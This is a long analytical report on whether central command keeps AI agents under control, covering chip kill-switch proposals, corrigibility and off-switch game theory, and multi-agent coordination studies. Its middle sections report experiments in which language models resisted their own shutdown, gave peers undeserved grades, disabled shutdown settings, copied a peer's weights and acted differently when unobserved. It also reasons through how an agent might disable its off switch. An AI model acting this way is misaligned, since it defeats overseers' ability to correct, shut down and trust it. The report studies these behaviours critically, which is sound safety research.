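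Training machines to follow the law is harder still. In a constitutional crisis, officials and courts may disagree about what is legal, and the machine may not have enough information to judge. A machine that can refuse an abusive order may also refuse a lawful one in wartime, or an enemy may persuade it to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge most of these difficulties. They also acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but hope that other powerful people would resist and that many would-be plotters would act only if they saw an easy opportunity. That is plausible, but the paper relies on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, so it can't show how often the safeguards would work.

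### Should AI chips have a remote off switch?

A disable switch in AI chips would let a distant authority, such as a government or the manufacturer, control the chips after they were sold. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed location checks and restrictions on starting up the chips, to stop smugglers taking them to China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over claims that its chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely.

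In August 2025 Nvidia denied that its processors contain kill switches or backdoors and argued against adding them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* describes a built-in kill switch as a single point of failure that would help hackers. The company says its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

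The company's best argument is that one stolen key or one flaw could disable many chips at once, a common-cause failure. But a law could limit the switch to the most powerful data-centre chips and require a quorum to use it. That would reduce the danger from a stolen key, though not from a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Access required a quorum of sorts, since two agencies each held half of the key to every chip. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published the chip's best-known flaw, which let users encrypt messages without giving the government access. This is good evidence that built-in controls can fail, but weaker evidence that outsiders will capture them.

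Nvidia's opponents mostly defend location checks, a more modest measure than a disable switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says these checks can work without kill switches, backdoors or hardware changes. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Supporters want these checks because smuggling is common. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

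The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would make chips less secure. Any added function can contain flaws. Someone who broke into a system that only records locations would learn where the chips are, but someone who captured a disable switch could turn them off.

The industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible has become hard to defend. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In late November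 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. The announcement settles only part of the question, because smugglers who tamper with the chips are harder to track than cooperative customers.

The argument for a disable switch is that a location check can't stop a smuggled chip from running. But the switch's designer again has to balance reliable shutdown against the risk of accidental shutdown. A signed shutdown order would never reach a chip whose owner kept it offline. A licence that expires unless the authority renews it would work offline, but a failure at the licensing office could shut down lawful users everywhere.

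The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill. Her sources were anonymous, and Congress had not yet passed the package.

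*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. That version allows periodic inspections in place of electronic checks and gives the department a year to impose the first requirements. If a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, the department receives a report. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections announced in advance give smugglers time to move the evidence, and that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

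A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that it covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A developer could probably comply through the software that runs its data centres, without any switch in the chips, but that would not stop a stolen copy of the model from running on someone else's hardware.

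## Does central command keep agents from pursuing goals of their own?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and a signature can prove that a shutdown order is genuine. But a capable agent might ignore the order or keep it from arriving. Some engineers expect the structure around an agent to prevent this. Others argue that whether an agent obeys depends on how it chooses its actions, which the chain of command doesn't determine.

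### Agents that run only when called

In the imagined drone force, a commander program runs once per frame and keeps no memory of its own between frames. It handles one kind of task, and the drones below it choose only among permitted actions. An agent with these limits has little room to pursue goals of its own, because it can't work on them between frames, remember them in the next frame or take forbidden actions to achieve them.

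The filter on actions is much of what keeps a drone from pursuing goals of its own. It is stricter than a penalty because it removes a forbidden action no matter how highly the drone scores it. Suppose the drone subtracts 50 points for harming civilians. It would hold fire on a target worth 40 points but shoot at one worth 60, whereas a filter would block the shot in both cases. The commenter's design uses a filter for disabled weapons but protects civilians only through the score, so its operators can override that protection.

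The engineer Eric Drexler made a more general case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), objecting to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with plans for the world. He argued that companies build AI to perform tasks, and that a very capable system could consist of many services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. A translation service could surpass every human translator without aims outside the text. Even the work of improving AI could be split among services, so progress wouldn't require an agent that rewrites itself.

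For large decisions, Drexler imagined some systems proposing plans, others criticising them, and people choosing. He thought it would be hard for systems with different training and information to collude. He claimed that people could get most of the benefits of a powerful agent with long-term goals without building one, not that building one was impossible. Ordinary software supports this view, since nobody worries that a route planner will resist deletion.

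But memory is harder to remove than it looks. The commander helps produce the values agreed in each frame and receives them in the next, so it could use them to carry a plan forward. Language-model agents can do the same by leaving notes in files that later calls read. An agent can also pursue an aim without any memory. A chess program that sees only the current position still plays towards checkmate, because it can work out from the board which moves would help.

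A filter also blocks only the actions its designers thought to forbid. A drone forbidden to fire on a building could still bring down the roof by ramming a column. Designers could forbid the result instead, but then the filter is only as reliable as the drone's predictions of what its actions will cause.

Commercial pressure also works against Drexler's proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that people will prefer systems that choose their own actions because they will outperform systems that only advise. Today's language-model teams fall somewhere between the two predictions. A worker with a single brief resembles one of Drexler's services, but an orchestrator that runs for the whole job, keeps notes and decides which workers to start looks much more like an agent.

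### What an assigned goal leaves open

An order can specify an action, such as turning left, or a goal, such as clearing a building. Upper tiers mostly have to give goals, because dictating every movement would bring back the bandwidth shortage that made lsusr want autonomous drones. An agent given a goal chooses the means, including any intermediate goals.

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that some intermediate aims, including staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's present goals, help with almost any final goal. An agent with no fear of death can still avoid shutdown because it works out that it can't finish the job once someone switches it off.

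Suppose a delivery robot tries to maximise the number of parcels it delivers. It can deliver 100 a day, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off in the morning before it has delivered any, so on average it delivers 90. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to deliver five parcels, it can deliver 95 instead. The robot will disable the switch unless something else stops it, and it might do so without disobeying any order.

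A hierarchy can spread a goal that the orchestrator formed on its own. If an orchestrator decides that it needs more computing power and tells a worker to get some, the worker follows the order but serves a goal that the user never set and might not approve. The more reliably the lower tiers obey, the further the orchestrator's mistakes or private goals will spread.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies to agents that weigh the long-run consequences of their actions for a goal. A robot that planned only for the next parcel would gain much less from disabling the switch, so narrow tasks help. Developers also don't build language models to maximise a single quantity, and only experiments can show how far the models behave as if they were built that way. But an agent given a short task may still plan far ahead. The commenter would train the drone force's lower tiers in simulated battles,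 and training that rewards victory can teach an agent to value moves that bring benefits much later.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask how to build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a stop button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

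This last demand matters especially in a command hierarchy, where agents start other agents. If an orchestrator stops on command but the twenty workers it started keep running, the shutdown is incomplete.

Soares and colleagues study a small case of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button can fail in two ways. Suppose the delivery robot's designer credits it with a fixed number of parcels for shutting down. If the credit is below 50, the robot still does better by disabling the switch. If it is above 100, the robot does better by getting itself switched off, and it might do something harmful to provoke its owner into doing so.

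A credit between 50 and 100 works, but that range depends on how hard the switch is to disable. If the robot loses one parcel by disabling it, instead of five, the credit has to be between 90 and 100. The credit also has to change with the number of parcels the robot can expect to deliver. If someone gave the robot a van that let it deliver 1,000 parcels a day, a credit of 100 would be far too low.

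Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the credit so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. In the version the paper analyses, the agent won't give up anything to influence the button, but it also won't give up anything to keep the button working in the machines it builds.

Suppose the agent is writing software for the cranes on a building site. Making the cranes obey the stop button would delay the work a little and reduce the agent's score from 100 to 99. If the agent leaves this feature out and someone presses the button, the cranes keep moving, which the designers rate at minus one million. But the adjustment cancels that loss, because it raises the agent's expected score after a press to what it would have been without one. So the agent compares 100 with 99 and leaves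 the feature out.

The adjustment can also give an agent a reason to shut itself down after bad luck. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment gives it the same expectation after a press, so it builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

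Soares and colleagues also doubt that a designer can solve the problem with penalties for deceiving people or for building agents without stop buttons. An agent with something to gain from deception would look for a kind the penalty didn't cover. The drone force's filter has the same weakness if the drones ever have a reason to look for ways around it.

The 2015 paper concluded that none of the proposals it examined met all the requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon the idea of an agent that maximises a score. It also noted that shutting down is hard to define, because an agent that lets go of all its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby. Cruise's engineers faced the same difficulty in choosing a safe state for a car.

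### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure whether its plan is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that wants what is best for a human but doesn't know whether the action it is considering would be. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

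Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always allows good actions and vetoes bad ones, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. If the human decides wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20, or 4.4.

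The robot should therefore wait even for a fairly unreliable human, up to an error rate of about 46%. Redundancy among the humans also helps. If three people vote and each is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and waiting is worth 5.6.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

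where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it. The incentive is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. In the example, it is 7 − 1 = 6 with a perfect human and 4.4 − 1 = 3.4 with the fallible one. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
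|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses 2 by waiting for the fallible one. With the fallible human, it stops waiting once it is more than about 89% confident of that value.

This can benefit the human. If the robot is 95% confident and its confidence is justified, acting at once gives the human 8.5 on average, compared with 7.4 if the robot waits. But if it is 95% confident when such actions are good only 70% of the time, it ignores the off switch when the human most needs it, and the human gets 1 on average instead of 4.4.

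A robot's uncertainty about what people want also tends to shrink as it watches them. After long enough, it may decide that it knows what they want and has nothing more to learn from their vetoes. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The robot may also learn the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and investigate carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives further examples in which programming mistakes lead a robot of this kind to disregard a shutdown order.

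More fundamentally, the game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. The delivery robot could be very unsure how many parcels it will deliver and still have no reason to wait for permission, because its owner's veto would only reduce the number. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if the human knows something relevant to the agent's own goal.

The human in the game can also judge the action without delay. In practice, waiting for a human can cause problems, as it did for the Waymo cars that stood at intersections where the traffic lights were out until a helper answered. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where each player may see only part of the situation. An agent that has read a log its supervisor hasn't seen may be right to think that a veto would be based on missing information.

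Designers can still learn from the game that an agent is more willing to defer when it keeps some doubt about whether it has understood its goal, and when the centre is good enough at judging plans to be worth consulting. A hierarchy can provide better judges, but the doubt has to come from the agent's design or training.

### Do language models accept shutdown?

Several current language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports this result from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message.

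Clearer orders can greatly reduce resistance to shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers told a Gemini model explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and it always complied, even when told that its machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in about 500 samples. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, but the result suggests that much of the earlier resistance came from conflicting instructions.

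In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would pursue a goal that nobody had assigned. They gave it a routine job at a fictional company, OpenBrain, where doing the job faithfully would cause another model, its "peer", to be shut down. Nobody told the model to protect the peer, and it learned only how the two had got on in the past.

The study had six scenarios. In two, the model graded the peer's financial results or its answers to questions, and the peer would be shut down if the grade was poor. A third also gave the model access to the setting that controlled the shutdown. A fourth compared the model's behaviour when it believed the company was watching and when it believed nobody was. In the remaining two, the model moved or deleted files on a server about to close, including the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

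According to a supplement to the group's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the researchers recorded how often a model gave its peer an undeserved passing grade, switched off the shutdown setting, or copied the peer's weights to another server. They also measured how much more often the model failed to carry out the peer's shutdown when it believed nobody was watching. To exclude ordinary leniency in grading, they subtracted the rate of inflated grades in runs where the instructions didn't mention shutdown.

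All eight models tried to protect their peers in some way. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99%, when the record showed good cooperation, but they also protected uncooperative peers. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%.

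Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The company can at least see and respond to an open refusal, which it can't do with a falsified grade.

Some models also resisted their own shutdown more often when a peer was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when a peer was present and in 1% when there was none. In a separate experiment, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang also found that some models complied fully.

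### How far can we trust the peer study?

The set-ups were artificial. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics attributed the results to the experiment's design and suggested that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Potter replied that the team had "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team didn't know what caused the behaviour. The models might be playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, or applying what they learned about avoiding harm too broadly.

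Some details of the scenarios probably encouraged the behaviour. The model's memory contained only its history with the peer, which hints that the history matters. The instructions also said that the model couldn't ask for clarification, so an agent that suspected a mistake couldn't wait for a human decision, the course that the off-switch game supports. In one scenario the notice said only to clear the disk, and a careful human administrator might also have copied a huge and apparently valuable file before deleting it.

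The follow-up paper adds controls for several of these doubts. The researchers gave explicit orders not to inflate grades or move files, used the names of real AI companies, and replaced the history of cooperation with small talk about weather and travel. They removed the passage that urged the model to keep working. They also replaced the peer's weights with a customer database, to test whether models save any file that looks valuable. This comparison is important because the original counts of copied weights had no such baseline.

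The group also ran the two file scenarios in two tools that developers use for real work, running each scenario 100 times in each tool. In 16 of the 400 runs, an agent discovered that the supposed weights file was almost entirely zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. This is some evidence that the models weren't merely playing along with a test, though a model could suspect a test without inspecting the file.

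*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a partial replication posted to LessWrong, repeated the main experiments with five of the models. In most scenarios, it confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. The 99.7% figure comes from Gemini 3 Flash, so it may describe only one version of that model.

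The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. Across the four models tested, the rates for human and AI colleagues didn't differ significantly. This counts against the idea that AI systems are particularly loyal to each other. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits the evidence better, but that reluctance still makes a model an unreliable judge of its colleagues.

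The models don't seem to have merely misread their instructions. In 99% of cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. Training may also change the form of the misbehaviour without reducing it. At three stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of misbehaviour stayed between 15 and 18 percentage points. Weight copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while sparing the peer when unobserved rose from 0.7 to 5.0. One small model isn't enough to show that training generally has this effect, but a developer who measured only weight copying would have seen a large improvement.

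There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, cites a report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems. It found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or took deceptive or covert action. This category is much broader than protecting a peer, so the figure doesn't measure how often the behaviour in the experiments occurs in practice.

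### Which failures can a hierarchy limit?

An agent can fail its central authority by using forbidden means to reach an assigned goal, by pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, or by resisting correction because it trusts its own evidence. A hierarchy is best at limiting the first of these, partly because the centre can often say in advance what an agent must not do. Stating which order takes priority can also remove much of the resistance to shutdown, as the experiments with clearer instructions showed. If breaking a rule would do serious harm, the designer can enforce it outside the agent, for example by denying the delivery robot access to its own off switch.

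Those barriers have to hold against agents that are good at getting round them. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, OpenAI's internal agents built a message board without authorisation and then, in 2026, hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

When an agent pursues an unassigned goal, the centre may also not know what to forbid, but it can still limit what each agent knows and controls. The grader in the peer study could have scored the answers without knowing that a low score meant shutdown, and it didn't need access to the shutdown setting. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the average score with the threshold. These limits wouldn't remove the model's tendency to protect its peer, but the model would have much less opportunity to act on it.

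Adding another tier of supervision helps less if the supervisor has the same tendency as the agents it oversees, just as extra monitors add little when they all miss the same problems. Drexler's advice to use diverse systems is sensible, but earlier research on correlated errors suggests that models from different companies are less diverse than they look. All eight models in the peer study also showed the behaviour.

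Hierarchy is least effective against an agent that resists correction because it trusts its own evidence. The agent may accept that the centre has authority over it and that the order is genuine, but believe that the centre would change its mind if it knew what the agent knows. More signatures on the order won't persuade the agent, but better judgement at the centre might, as the calculation with three human voters suggests. An off switch also works, as long as the agent really can't reach it and other agents don't depend on the same machine.

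A designer may not want to eliminate refusal, since a machine that never refuses would carry out a leader's illegal orders. But refusing to do harm is different from preventing one's own shutdown. An agent can refuse to fire on a crowd and still let its operators switch it off. The order to fire and the order to shut down may carry the same valid signature, so the agent has to tell them apart by their content.

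## What does central command do to errors, cost and performance?

Limiting what each agent knows and controls also changes how well a team works. An orchestrator may catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the user. But writing briefs and reading reports takes effort, and workers may carry out the orchestrator's own mistakes. Experiments with language-model agents have found large gains from central command on some tasks and large losses on others.

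### Where a commander helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared five ways of organising agents. It tested them in 260 combinations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

The simplest arrangement was a single agent. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A decentralised team discussed the task in rounds to reach a consensus. A centralised team had an orchestrator that divided the task among three workers and checked their results. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its workers could talk to each other.

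This table gives the share of tasks completed in five of the six sets:

| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 55% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 32% | 34.7% | 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |

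Centralised teams did best on financial analysis, where their success rate was 80.8% higher than a single agent's. This work is easy to divide when, for example, a team assesses a merger. One worker can follow news about regulators, another can search company filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. A single agent had to search these sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly.

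Central command explains only part of the gain, because decentralised teams did almost as well and even independent agents gained 57%. The teams may also have gained from taking more steps. Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same computing budget, but their settings allowed a single agent ten steps and three centralised workers up to 45 between them (three steps each in up to five rounds).

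Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks into place and craft the wall. In centralised teams, one worker looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting. Centralised teams' success rate was 50.3% below a single agent's. Independent agents, which had no commander, had the largest loss in the study, 70%, on the same task.

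Decentralised teams were ahead on web browsing (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%), while centralised teams scored about the same as a single agent. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, centralised teams completed 27.8%, compared with 34.4% for one agent. That set and the software set had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. Across all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

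### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues also counted turns (rounds of reasoning and response) and measured how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each success took.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Successes per token (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | – | 1 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 0.35 |
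| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.20 |

A centralised team uses about three times as many tokens per success as a single agent, but hardly more than a decentralised team, whose agents discuss the task as equals. Decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams also send nearly the same number of messages, about 11 per task (turns multiplied by average messages per turn). Most of the extra tokens go to coordination itself, with or without a commander. Hybrid teams, which combine central command with discussion among equals, use the most tokens.

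Developers can avoid some of this cost. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of five agents that share an 8,192-token plan over 50 steps. If the orchestrator sends the whole plan to every agent at every step, the plan takes about two million tokens (5 × 50 × 8,192), mostly to repeat unchanged text. If the plan changes only five times, each agent needs at most six copies, and the total falls to about 246,000.

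Parakhin borrows the method from computer processors, which mark an old copy of data as invalid and fetch the new version only when they need it. In simulations that didn't run any language models, this saved 95% of the tokens when a document changed in 5% of steps, and 84% when it changed in half of them. The saving depends on agents looking up the plan only when they need it, because a model that keeps the plan in its prompt reads all of it again at every call.

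### Does a commander stop errors from spreading?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team. These figures can't be multiples of the final error rate, because a single agent failed on about 53% of tasks on average, and either multiple of that would exceed 100%.

The figures come from execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. They estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level measure, which divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but their own average success rates give a slightly lower range:

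| Arrangement | Amplification in traces | Failures compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

On average, a centralised team fails about as often as a single agent, but the difference varies widely between tasks. Centralised teams failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent on financial analysis and 1.66 times as often on crafting.

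The traces suggest that an orchestrator catches some kinds of mistake. Agents overlooked information they had already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Contradictions also fell, from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. But teams also make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or assigning the same job twice. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

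### Can a developer predict which arrangement will work?

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict success from the language model's capability, the task and the arrangement of agents. It explained only about 37% of the variation in combinations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373), or 41% with a better measure of capability. A simpler version that used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% (R² = 0.360), so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

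The full model was better at ranking the arrangements and picked the best one in 87% of the held-back cases, though those cases came from the same six sets of tasks. When the researchers tried three newer models on web browsing, the formula wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would win.

They also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks, and call this their most robust finding. The rule held in 15 of the 16 cases they checked on the software and command-line tasks. But decentralised teams gained on office work, where a single agent already completed 62.9% of the tasks. The effect was also no longer significant in their statistical model once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks (p = 0.105). The less surprising result, that teams do well on tasks that single agents also do well on, held up. Developers can use the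 45% figure as a rule of thumb, but they should still test a single agent and a team on their own task.

Newer models might need a commander less because they can do more alone, or benefit more because they follow instructions better. The web-browsing test gives some support to the second possibility:

| Model | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
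| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

All three newer models did at least slightly better with a commander, whereas the older models had gained nothing on average. GPT-5.2's three-point gain could easily be due to chance.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of coordinating agents, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All five used the same prompts and tools, with no web search. The study controlled the information because a team that reads more sources than a single agent may do better for that reason alone, which may also explain the gains on financial analysis.

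No two of the five arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, but a test with only 100 questions could easily have missed a moderate difference. Forecasting is also harder to divide into separate jobs than financial research, so a commander had less opportunity to help.

### What happens when one agent is faulty?

The agents in these comparisons made only their ordinary mistakes, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults into six existing systems in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They tested the systems on programming, maths, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. In some runs they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made errors that were hard to notice, and in others they altered its messages directly, corrupting a fifth of the lines.

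With one faulty agent, the average score on a 100-point scale fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups, where all members talk to each other, and 23.7 in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. When no agent was faulty, the structures differed much less. With GPT-4o, all three scored between 67 and 68. With GPT-3.5, hierarchies scored lowest, at 53.0, compared with 54.4 for flat groups and 55.6 for chains.

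Only two systems represented each structure, though, and one chain and one flat group could only write programs. On the other three tasks, the results for chains and for flat groups therefore each come from a single system.

The word "hierarchical" is also broad here. In one of the two hierarchies, two agents debate and a judge decides the answer. Comparing two attempts at the same job is closer to redundancy than to command. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

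The two hierarchies also performed very differently. When GPT-3.5 agents wrote programs and one agent's messages were corrupted, the hierarchy that used debate lost 8.5 points. The other, AgentVerse, lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT, one of the chains. AgentVerse's relative loss was smaller than MetaGPT's because it started from a higher score, but much of the apparent benefit of hierarchy in that test came from the debate.

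Huang and colleagues ran a closer test of command with four GPT-3.5 agents answering maths questions. When one agent led the other three, a fault reduced the score from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the kind of fault. When all four exchanged answers as equals, the same faults reduced it from 28% to 20% or 16%. This favours having a leader, but the test had only 50 questions, so the losses differ by one or two questions.

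A chain can get much of the same protection without a commander. Huang and colleagues added an inspector, an extra agent that checked and corrected every message, and told the other agents to challenge each other's work. In one chain with a faulty agent, these changes raised the programming score from 43.3 to 75.0, close to the fault-free score of 76.2.

### A faulty planner

In the main experiments, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as the programmer or one of the debaters. The small loss in hierarchies therefore shows how well a commander copes with a bad subordinate, but these experiments didn't test the effect of a bad commander.

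Huang and colleagues tested this in AgentVerse by adding a second faulty agent on maths questions. The solver, which works out the answers, was faulty in every case:

| Faulty agents | Corrupted messages | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20% | 16% |
| Solver and critic | 14% | 14% |
| Solver and planner | 12% | 2% |

A bad planner did the most damage under both types of fault. With corrupted messages, the team answered only one fewer question out of 50 correctly with a bad planner than with a bad critic. With rewritten instructions, it answered seven correctly with a bad critic and one with a bad planner.

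Tests with a single faulty agent also suggest that errors higher in the hierarchy do more damage. On programming, MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who tells the engineer what to build. A reviewer can catch a bad program by checking it against the plan, but that check may miss errors in the plan itself.

### The orchestrator as a bottleneck

An orchestrator can fail without being sabotaged. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four centralised systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and classified the systems' failures by hand. They attributed 67.7% to the orchestrator, which planned badly or gave work to the wrong agent, and the rest to the workers. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79%, in a system that had to combine conflicting reports from several searches.

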